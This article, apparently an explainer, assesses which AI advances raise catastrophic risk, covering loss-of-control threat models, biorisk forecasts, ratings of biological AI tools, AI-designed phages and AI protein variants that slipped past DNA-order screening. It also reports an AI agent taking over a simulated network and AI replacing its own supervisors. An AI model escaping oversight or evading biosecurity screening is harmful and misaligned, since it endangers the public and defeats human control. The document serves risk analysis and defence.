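# Which AI capability advances raise catastrophic risk

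## Three kinds of AI advance: narrow systems, general agents and infrastructure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns to do tasks from data or experience, without anyone writing out the steps. A capability advance is a new or improved ability of AI systems, or a new means of producing or running such abilities. Some advances affect catastrophic risk, the chance of an event with mass deaths or of a lasting loss of human control over the future, much more than others. Examples of advances include a program that plays the board game Go better, a program that predicts more accurately how a mutation will change a virus, an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) that learns to break into company networks, and a cheaper chip. The size of the technical achievement is a poor guide to how much an advance raises the risk.

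Programs have beaten the best human Go players since 2016 without killing or injuring anyone. The hacking agent also exists. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and had not deliberately added any vulnerabilities to the network.

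### What counts as a catastrophe, and the routes to one

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts harm as catastrophic if it is on the scale of several million deaths or severely disrupts the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets a higher threshold, with about a tenth of the world's people affected. That is about 800 million people today, though not all of them need to die. Its examples include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million. Both works reserve "existential" for disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

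The most straightforward way AI could contribute to a catastrophe is deliberate misuse, in which someone wants to kill many people and an AI system supplies knowledge or labour they lacked. The system may work exactly as its makers intended, so making AI more obedient does nothing to prevent this. In loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of the people in charge, and they cannot stop it. This can lead to disaster without anyone wanting it. Chin lists a sudden form and a gradual form of loss of control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building smarter-than-human AI, describes a version of the gradual form in which AI becomes so useful that people let it make most of their key decisions.

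War or breakdown between states can happen without a malfunction or a terrorist. Aguirre argues that major powers will act if they believe a rival is developing a technology that could give it a decisive advantage. If so, that belief alone could lead to fighting before the technology works. Among the taxonomies, Chin gives geopolitical risk its own heading, while Grey and Segerie treat races between developers as an amplifier of other risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, but its chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, not war.

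An advance can raise risk through one route without affecting the others, so each route needs to be considered separately. A better virus predictor, for example, might help a murderer but barely affects whether people can switch off an AI system. The hacking agent could plausibly raise risk through every route.

### The three classes and their blurred edges

A narrow system performs one kind of task, sometimes far better than people. The usual example is AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind. Aguirre points out that narrow systems, like ordinary software, have a predictable scope even when their output is unpredictable, which matters for safety. A top chess program, for example, makes moves no human could foresee, but it only plays chess.

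A general agent can plan and act over many steps, with tools, across many kinds of task. The models that AISI tested are in this category because they are general-purpose models rather than programs built for hacking. Enabling infrastructure covers chips, data centres, training methods, agent software and released model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Infrastructure causes no harm itself but, as with cheaper chips, makes other capabilities stronger, cheaper or more widespread.

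The remaining example, the virus predictor, is a biological tool, meaning a narrow system trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. It belongs to the same class as the Go program, so the class alone does not determine how dangerous a system is.

The line between narrow and general systems is also blurred. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, and another biological model, Evo 2, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks. A model that predicts protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design cyclic peptides. Aguirre puts MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns several board games and video games, on the general side.

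A general model fine-tuned for biology (trained further on biological data) is harder still to classify. If it can still read papers, write code and plan an experiment, it is a general system with a speciality. If its developers have set it up only to take in a gene sequence and return a score, it works as a narrow tool. The sensible rule is to class a system by what it can do in the form people use. Under that rule, a plain chatbot is general but not an agent, and a model's role changes when its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then build on them.

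### How these systems work

Most general systems are built on a language model, a large neural network whose weights developers adjust repeatedly until it predicts the next piece of a text well. Aguirre argues that this training teaches a network broad skills because the text contains the products of countless different tasks, and the network can predict it well only by learning something about how to do them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

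Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For a language model, the reward may come from people's ratings of its answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo learned from professional games and from self-play. Self-play is useful because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner and nobody has to supply new games. But it works best where there is a clear winner, and most tasks people give language models don't have one.

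Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. With more of it, a model can write out long chains of intermediate reasoning, or try several solutions and compare them. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, used between 10²¹ and 10²² arithmetic operations on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test. A competent person solves one of these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. Training GPT-4, an earlier model, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so by these figures o3 would use as much computation on 2,000 to 20,000 puzzles. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much computation the owner of the chips devotes to running it.

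Agent software, which developers often call scaffolding, is the code around a model that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and go on to the next step without waiting for a person. Long tasks are hard for such systems because each step is another chance to fail. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step is 97% reliable, the system completes the task with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 98%, and even a 200-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that any error ruins the task, so agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better. Even so, a modest gain in reliability can turn a system that is useless for long tasks into one that finishes them.

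### Aguirre's three properties

"AGI" normally stands for artificial general intelligence, and people use it loosely to mean human-level AI. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, considers that definition nearly useless. People differ too much in ability for there to be one human level, and AI systems are already far better than people at some things and worse at others. Aguirre instead uses the letters for three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans, and Aguirre thinks this combination poses the gravest risk.

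The reasoning is that a system lacking any one of these properties is limited in a way that helps people control it. A narrow system stays in its domain, a passive one waits for somebody to act on its output, and a weak one fails at difficult tasks. A system high in all three properties has none of these limits and can replace people entirely, presumably including those whose job was to supervise it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a later paper in which Aguirre argues that a tool gives power to its user, while AI that is more intelligent, general and autonomous will increasingly "absorb power".

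*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) helps place real systems by scoring four of them from 0 to 5. It uses two of Aguirre's properties, autonomy and generality, but replaces intelligence with goal complexity and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Place in Aguirre's scheme |
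|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Highly capable, narrow |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Autonomous, narrow |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | General, largely passive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | General, partly autonomous |

Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not propose it. The car would score 14, one point more than the agent, though all it can do is drive. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as the agent but differs in that its actions affect only the board. The agent's row is also out of date. A long-running agent of late 2026 that can move through a hardened network unaided is much nearer to the triple intersection than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was.

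Aguirre bases proposals for liability and licensing on this scheme, but adds in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter treatment "even if narrow and passive". This exception is right, because someone bent on misuse can act autonomously themselves and needs the system only for the expertise they lack. The triple intersection is a good guide to the risk of loss of control, but for misuse, a system's area of expertise can matter more than any of the three properties.

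### Millidge's two dimensions

In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge offered a simpler classification, which separates misuse from takeover by an AI system acting on its own. Millidge argues that takeover requires both general knowledge and agency. A system gets general knowledge from training on a broad domain that resembles, and probably includes much of, the real world. Agency here means steering the world towards a chosen state over long periods, as opposed to predicting data. AlphaGo has agency but no general knowledge, while GPT-4 had general knowledge but, in Millidge's judgement, almost no agency, so neither seemed to pose a takeover risk. Millidge suggests that takeover may also require direct means of acting on the world, since even a brilliant agent would struggle to escape if it could output only tic-tac-toe moves.

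Millidge sometimes presents this as a claim about extinction risk in general, but it holds only for takeover. The post's example of misuse is an AI trained in virology that designs a virus to wipe out humanity because somebody asked it to, and such an AI would not need agency. Millidge broadly expects existing law and institutions to cope with misuse, but gives little argument for this.

Millidge's category of general knowledge also combines generality and intelligence, which Aguirre treats separately. An assistant that books the wrong flights therefore falls in Millidge's dangerous quadrant, whereas Aguirre would call it weak and treat it leniently.

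Millidge and Aguirre mainly disagree about whether the dimensions stay separate. Millidge calls them "pretty orthogonal in practice", with GPT-4 as the main evidence. Aguirre thinks that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. GPT-4 shows that generality can exist without much agency, but not that agency is hard to add, and events since 2023 fit Aguirre's view better. Developers have given language models tools and agent software, and they use reinforcement learning to reward correct results, which is closer to Millidge's idea of agency than predicting text is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. A passive general model is therefore safer than an agent only as long as nobody with access to it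 turns it into one.

### The missing chip

Neither map has a place for cheaper chips, which have no autonomy, generality or intelligence. Millidge does not discuss infrastructure. Aguirre discusses it at length, but separately from the three-property diagram, as a means for governments to control AI. Aguirre argues that large-scale computation is expensive, easy to count and dependent on hardware from a few firms, so a cap on it could hold back the most dangerous systems.

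The omission matters because a system can come within reach of far more groups without becoming more autonomous, general or intelligent. Aguirre's essay itself cites a study in which the cost of a given level of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year, while the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both rates held for the strongest systems, the cost of building a system with the same abilities would fall each year to 0.7 ÷ 2.5, or 28%, of the previous year's. A training run that cost $100 million would cost a little over $2 million three years later. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because image recognition may be a poor guide to language models.

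The three-class scheme has a place for chips, training methods and agent software, but it doesn't distinguish degrees of risk within a class. Weak and powerful agents are grouped together, as are the Go program and the virus predictor. The problem is worse for infrastructure, because the catastrophic risk a chip adds depends on what people run on it. A chip adds none in a machine that plays Go, but it could add a good deal in a data centre that runs thousands of copies of a hacking agent.

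## How a new capability changes the chance of a catastrophe

How much risk an AI ability adds depends on who uses it and what obstacles they face. Suppose a model can teach a dangerous laboratory technique. For that to lead to mass deaths, someone with access to the model has to want to cause them and make an attempt, and each necessary step has to work despite any defences. The number of deaths then depends partly on how well the rest of the world responds.

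One way to put numbers on this chain is to multiply its parts for each group of possible attackers and add up the groups:

R = Σ (N × a × p × L)

R is the expected loss per year. For each group, N is the number of actors, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss when one does. People with and without access to a model belong in separate groups. The probability of success is p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, where each s is the probability of completing one necessary step. A defence that blocks attacks, such as a check on laboratory orders, lowers one of these step probabilities, while a defence that works afterwards, such as a vaccine, lowers L. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with an AI system than with the best means they had without it, and it can raise N, a, p or L.

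*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to fill in such a formula. Analysts estimate the terms for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each term would change if AI systems reached particular test scores, and draw random samples from the experts' ranges to get a spread of values for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same four terms to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk. No single term explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. These results are tentative because they rest on expert guesses.

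*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this form for one scenario, in which an individual or group of up to five people tries to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. The number of people capable of causing one rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rose only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people came from groups that Righetti judged less likely to try. It therefore helps to calculate the risk from each group separately.

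### Bottlenecks

If an attack has five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the whole attack succeeds about 3.6% of the time. An AI system that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to about 4.1%, or 1.11 times the original rate. A system that raises the hardest step from 0.1 to 0.5 increases it to 18%, five times the original rate. The first advance might look better on a test, because it produces a perfect score.

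In general, if a step already succeeds with probability s, perfecting it can multiply the chance of completing every step by at most 1/s. An advance therefore matters when it relieves the bottleneck, the step that most limits that chance.

Removing one bottleneck increases the effect of removing the others. In the example, perfecting the last step always doubles the success rate, but this adds under four percentage points before the hard step improves and 18 afterwards. The experts Righetti interviewed compared this to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer of defence has holes and removing several layers has a far larger effect than removing one. The risk from an advance therefore also depends on which other advances came first.

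Bottlenecks also differ between groups. A state laboratory may already have all the skills it needs for an attack and not carry one out because nobody in charge wants to. An AI tutor does little to change the chance of an attack by that laboratory, but it could greatly increase the chance of one by a determined beginner.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gives the correct overall rate only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. It usually does, because attackers differ in skill. If half of all attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance at each of two steps, and half are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance at each, the average for each step is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true overall rate is (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 0.41.

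If AI makes everyone certain to pass the first step, the chance of success rises only from 0.41 to 0.5, because most of the people who used to fail at the first step now fail at the second. Multiplying the averages gives a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so the simple formula can understate the original risk and overstate the uplift. Analysts can avoid these errors by treating the skilled and unskilled as separate groups, or by estimating each step only for people who have passed the earlier ones.

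The terms outside p can also depend on each other. In the cyberattack model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI leads less skilled people to attempt the most demanding kinds of intrusion. Most of them fail, so the extra attempts succeed less often than the existing ones. For easier attacks, AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate.

A step with a 10% chance of success is a serious obstacle to someone with one try, but ten independent tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. The risk therefore depends partly on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on making a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system that shortened the work could add a lot of risk simply because fewer people would give up before finishing.

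The formula is most useful for misuse, and some other routes to catastrophe do not fit it. Chin distinguishes linear pathways, such as the deliberate release of a biological weapon, from non-linear ones, in which feedback loops or small interacting failures cause a disaster. If two governments drift into war because each fears the other's AI programme, there is no sensible number of attempts to enter into the formula. Loss of control is also a poor fit, even if AI systems are counted as the actors, because copies of a model share its flaws and could all fail in the same way at once.

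### Lowering the barrier and raising the ceiling

An advance lowers the barrier if it lets more people do harm that experts could already do. It raises the ceiling if it makes possible worse harm than anyone could cause before. In the formula, lowering the barrier raises N, a or p, and raising the ceiling raises L.

Righetti concentrates on the barrier and so describes the estimates as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk. Including AI help with finding dangerous viruses raises Righetti's estimate of expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. An AI system might help by discovering something new or by gathering sensitive findings that scientists have already published.

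For catastrophic risk, the distinction matters more than the formula suggests, because R measures average loss and a catastrophe is a single enormous loss. Ten successful attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people, cause 10,000 expected deaths but no catastrophe. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 of an attack that kills five million amounts to only 5,000 expected deaths a year, all from a catastrophe. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, one can replace L with the probability that a successful attack passes the chosen death toll. The result, if small, roughly equals the yearly chance of at least one such attack.

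If a known harm is large enough to be a catastrophe, making it easier to cause is enough to raise catastrophic risk. For example, a tool that only let more people start a pandemic like that of 1918 would be very dangerous. But if the worst known attack of some kind would kill a few hundred people, even a very large increase in the number of people able to carry it out would probably not cause a catastrophe unless they acted together.

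### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025; "LLM" means large language model) is the most direct attempt to estimate how AI abilities change biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under 13 scenarios in which AI systems achieved certain results in the first quarter of 2026.

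The median expert put the risk at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked experts about safeguards, assuming that AI had enabled 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them. Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their strongest models private and prevent jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

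Most participants expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the virology test, OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team by April 2025. There are good reasons not to conclude from this that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

A conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause and effect. A respondent who imagines AI passing the test years early may also infer that AI is advancing quickly in every other way, and raise the forecast for that reason. The sample may also be unrepresentative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them the survey would take 5 to 15 hours, and that only 3% completed it. People who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to spend the time,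 though nobody has shown how far this affected the results.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the same institute, gives more reason for caution. They asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which beginners attempted three basic laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of those with language models would complete all three. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists' predictions were the furthest off. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't establish what current models would do, but it shows that a high score on a written test doesn't necessarily mean a model will relieve a bottleneck in the laboratory.

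The same forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and those who answered again after seeing the trial's results gave 0.2%. The institute ran this survey after o3 had passed the virology test, but the forecasts did not show the predicted jump to 1.5%. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, because they had different participants and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the results suggest that the first group's conditional answers are a poor guide to what well-informed people believe once the condition is met.

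Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of beginners with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold difference raised the median risk forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%, which makes sense if an attacker also faces other obstacles. The forecasts also included accidental releases, which depend little on what beginners can do. The middle half of the initial forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

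The surveys are decent evidence that specialists expect better laboratory help to raise the risk and safeguards to reduce it, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. Even a correct percentage would cover epidemics that kill far fewer people than the several million deaths Chin requires for a catastrophe.

### The state of defence

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argues that an AI system would need only certain crucial capabilities to be dangerous, such as biological warfare, hacking or social manipulation, and would not have to be better than people at everything. How good it would have to be depends on the circumstances. In Sotala's example, the level of offensive biological ability that poses a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against biological attack.

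Both versions of the safeguards question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey described the same AI ability, but the estimated risk fell by two-thirds because the defences changed. Risk can also rise when defences weaken. If hospitals stop updating their software, a hacking system that was no threat to them last year could become one without improving. A fixed test score is therefore an unreliable marker of danger unless somebody also tracks the defences.

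### Does slow adoption limit the danger?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a broader reason to doubt that new abilities quickly bring large effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and their spread through society, each of which takes time. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they consider the speed of technical progress much less important than it looks.

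Slow adoption by institutions is a weak objection to worries about misuse. A hospital that adopts a new system has to train staff, satisfy regulators and avoid mistakes. A lone attacker does not have to do any of this and can start using a model on the day it comes out. A criminal who needs one success in a hundred attempts may also accept an error rate that would bankrupt an airline.

In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. They say their argument about slow adoption concerns the labour market, and that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disputes the economic argument in *AI As Profoundly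 Abnormal Technology*, but misuse could be urgent even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about jobs.

Slow adoption may make misuse worse, because most defenders are organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted hacking. If attackers adopt a new tool in days and a power company takes two years, the delay leaves the company exposed for longer.

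They are nevertheless fairly optimistic about defence. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people can, but defenders gained a great deal from them because they had better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. For biological attacks, they point out that AI may supply information but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This is a good argument, but it is about bottlenecks rather than the speed of adoption, and it holds only as long as AI does not help attackers much in getting what they need.

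Adoption matters more for large attackers and for gradual loss of control. An army, like a company, has to fit a new system into its training and chain of command. People cannot hand most of their important decisions to AI until they have adopted it widely, so slow adoption would give them more time to notice that they are losing control and change course.

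## Narrow systems: why the domain decides the danger

A Go program takes in a board position and returns a move. It was trained to win games and has no information about people, buildings or computer networks. Even with that information, it could only choose where to place a stone. A criminal who stole the best Go program could use it only to cheat at Go. In the formula for expected loss, such a program therefore doesn't increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds or the number of deaths per attack.

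Making a board-game program more skilled doesn't make it more dangerous. Even one that won every game against today's best programs would have no effect beyond the board. Other developers could reuse its training methods in different kinds of systems, but the danger would then depend on what those systems do.

### The domain test

The example suggests assessing any narrow system by first asking whether skill in its domain acts on people, pathogens, weapons or critical systems such as power grids. If it doesn't, the system by itself adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, however good it becomes. Otherwise, the next questions are how much harm the skill makes possible and what else an attacker would need.

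"Act" here includes acting through other people. A program that designs proteins outputs a string of letters, which has no physical effect until a laboratory makes the protein. So the subject of a system's answers matters more than whether it controls a robot or only prints answers on a screen.

A narrow system built for a good purpose can also be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and others new. The model's domain was the effect of molecules on the body, which covers poisons as well as medicines.

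The toxic molecules also show why the test is only a first filter. Someone would still have to make and deliver a chemical from the list, and because poison does not spread from one victim to the next, killing millions would take an enormous quantity. The most worrying domains are those where harm can spread on its own, as with pathogens, or where the destructive force already exists, as with nuclear weapons.

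### The Global Risk Index

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 essay for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead judges that even within biology most AI tools present limited risks, but that some could help people design pathogens deadlier or more transmissible than any known. In the terms used earlier, these tools would raise the ceiling but do less to lower the barrier, because using them takes scientific knowledge and programming skill that beginners lack. General-purpose AI that can run the tools may remove this obstacle. Halstead also notes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI.

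A regulator therefore needs a way to find the few dangerous tools. The amount of computation used to train a language model is a rough guide to its abilities, but Halstead expects this measure to be less reliable for biological tools because they do such different things. For example, a small model that predicts a key property of a dangerous virus could pose more risk than a huge model that designs industrial enzymes.

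The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is an attempt to sort tools by what they can do and who can get them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, published it in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by one of RAND Europe's researchers, sets out the process. The team found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a search of the scientific literature and the rest through experts and targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of these for detailed assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. (Chan and colleagues give the first total as 1,107, but the number assessed is the same.)

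The tools fall into eight categories:

- viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogens' properties
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- prediction of how pathogens and their hosts interact
- experimental design, simulation and automation

Each tool's overall rating combines its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. A dangerous ability in an unfinished or private tool therefore counts for less than the same ability in one that works well and that anyone can download. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the two higher bands, and the shares in Zakaria's presentation match those counts.

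| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the index advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Half of the 57 assessed tools needed no immediate action, even though the team had picked them all from the most advanced in the field. "Biological" is therefore too broad a domain for the test, which works better on a specific skill, such as predicting how a mutation affects a virus's ability to evade immunity.

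According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the tools in the top band, or eight of 13, were fully open source. But availability is part of the rating, so open tools were more likely to end up in that band. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues report that the index shows no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the more dangerous tools. Another study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological tools. Halstead points out that users can usually remove safeguards from an open-source model easily and cheaply.

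A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it doesn't measure uplift. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment and recommends urgent testing of the priority ones. Halstead explains that fully testing a design tool might mean creating a dangerous new virus to see whether the design works, whereas chatbot tests usually check whether the chatbot will reveal something experts already know. Halstead therefore recommends starting with reviews of published evidence, which are safer but can't settle whether a tool would relieve an attacker's bottleneck.

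Outsiders also can't check individual ratings. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research competition, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note that the index does not name the tools it assessed, which they take to be a deliberate precaution. They add that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action. Secrecy is sensible, since a public ranking would show malicious users which tools to look for, but it means that readers have to trust the assessors.

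*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the research available at the time and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. It concluded that the language models and biological tools of the day posed no immediate risk. Its criticism of the methods still applies to the index, which rates what tools might contribute but does not test whether anyone could cause an outbreak with them. Its conclusion about risk is now a poor guide to the present because the field moves so fast. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the index team studied them.

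The index will go out of date for the same reason. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to track new tools. Automated web searches are eventually meant to find them, and a specialised language model will screen their technical descriptions before experts review the results. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get the detailed assessments. A separate calculator will estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developers enter, though RAND says the estimate will not amount to a safety certificate.

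Regular updates matter even more because there is no single place to control these tools. Zakaria counts developers in 76 countries for the full set and 24 for the 57 finalists, and many tools need only modest computing power. Nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release, so assessment is most useful beforehand. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes another RAND report, from August 2026, which proposes nine measures, including protecting biological tools and the data behind them. The report also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, presumably because an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive.

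### AI-designed viruses

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, have given the clearest demonstration of what these tools can now do. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that they used AI models to generate whole genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. The models produced thousands of genomes, with a well-studied phage called ΦX174 as the template, and the team made nearly 300 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked and could kill certain strains of *E. coli*, including some that had become resistant to the original phage.

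The aim was to treat infections by antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, hopes a mixture of different phages will be harder for bacteria to resist than a single phage.

Designing a whole genome is much harder than designing one gene, because the genes interact and a single bad change can stop the virus from working. A success rate of about one in 20 is therefore impressive, and high enough to be useful, because a laboratory can make a few hundred candidates and keep the ones that work.

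Phages do not infect people, so these 16 viruses pose no direct threat of a pandemic. The method that produced them is more worrying. In a commentary quoted by Scientific American, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praise the developers for deliberately leaving viruses that infect and kill humans out of the training data, but warn that further training could partly undo this precaution. Chan and colleagues cite a study that did so with Evo 2, one of the two models. The retrained model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, which is still well short of designing a new virus.

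As of September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. They distinguish five achievements that are easily confused: predicting what a sequence does, improving an existing one, writing a complete genome, making a living virus from it, and making one with hazardous properties. The phage work produced a living virus, but the virus was very small and the design had a close template. A pandemic pathogen would also have to reproduce well in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill, and a new sequence does not necessarily have any of these traits. The phage result weakens the argument that AI cannot design working viruses, but it gives little idea of how hard the remaining steps are.

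### DNA screening and its repair

A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and most people who want custom DNA order it from a company. Many of these companies use software to screen orders for sequences similar to known dangerous ones. AI design tools threaten this defence because they can produce a protein that may do the same thing as a dangerous one but has a different sequence.

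In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers found that thousands of AI-generated variants of dangerous proteins passed through existing screening systems undetected. The team quietly approached the makers of the software and worked with them to fix the weakness before publishing, as it explains in Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. According to Tessa and Anemone (2025), in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, a newsletter on preventing biological catastrophes, the journal also agreed to restrict access to the most sensitive data, the first formal arrangement of its kind by a leading journal.

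The researchers predicted from the proteins' structures that many of the thousands of variants might still work as toxins, but they did not make the dangerous ones to test this. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. Its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software.

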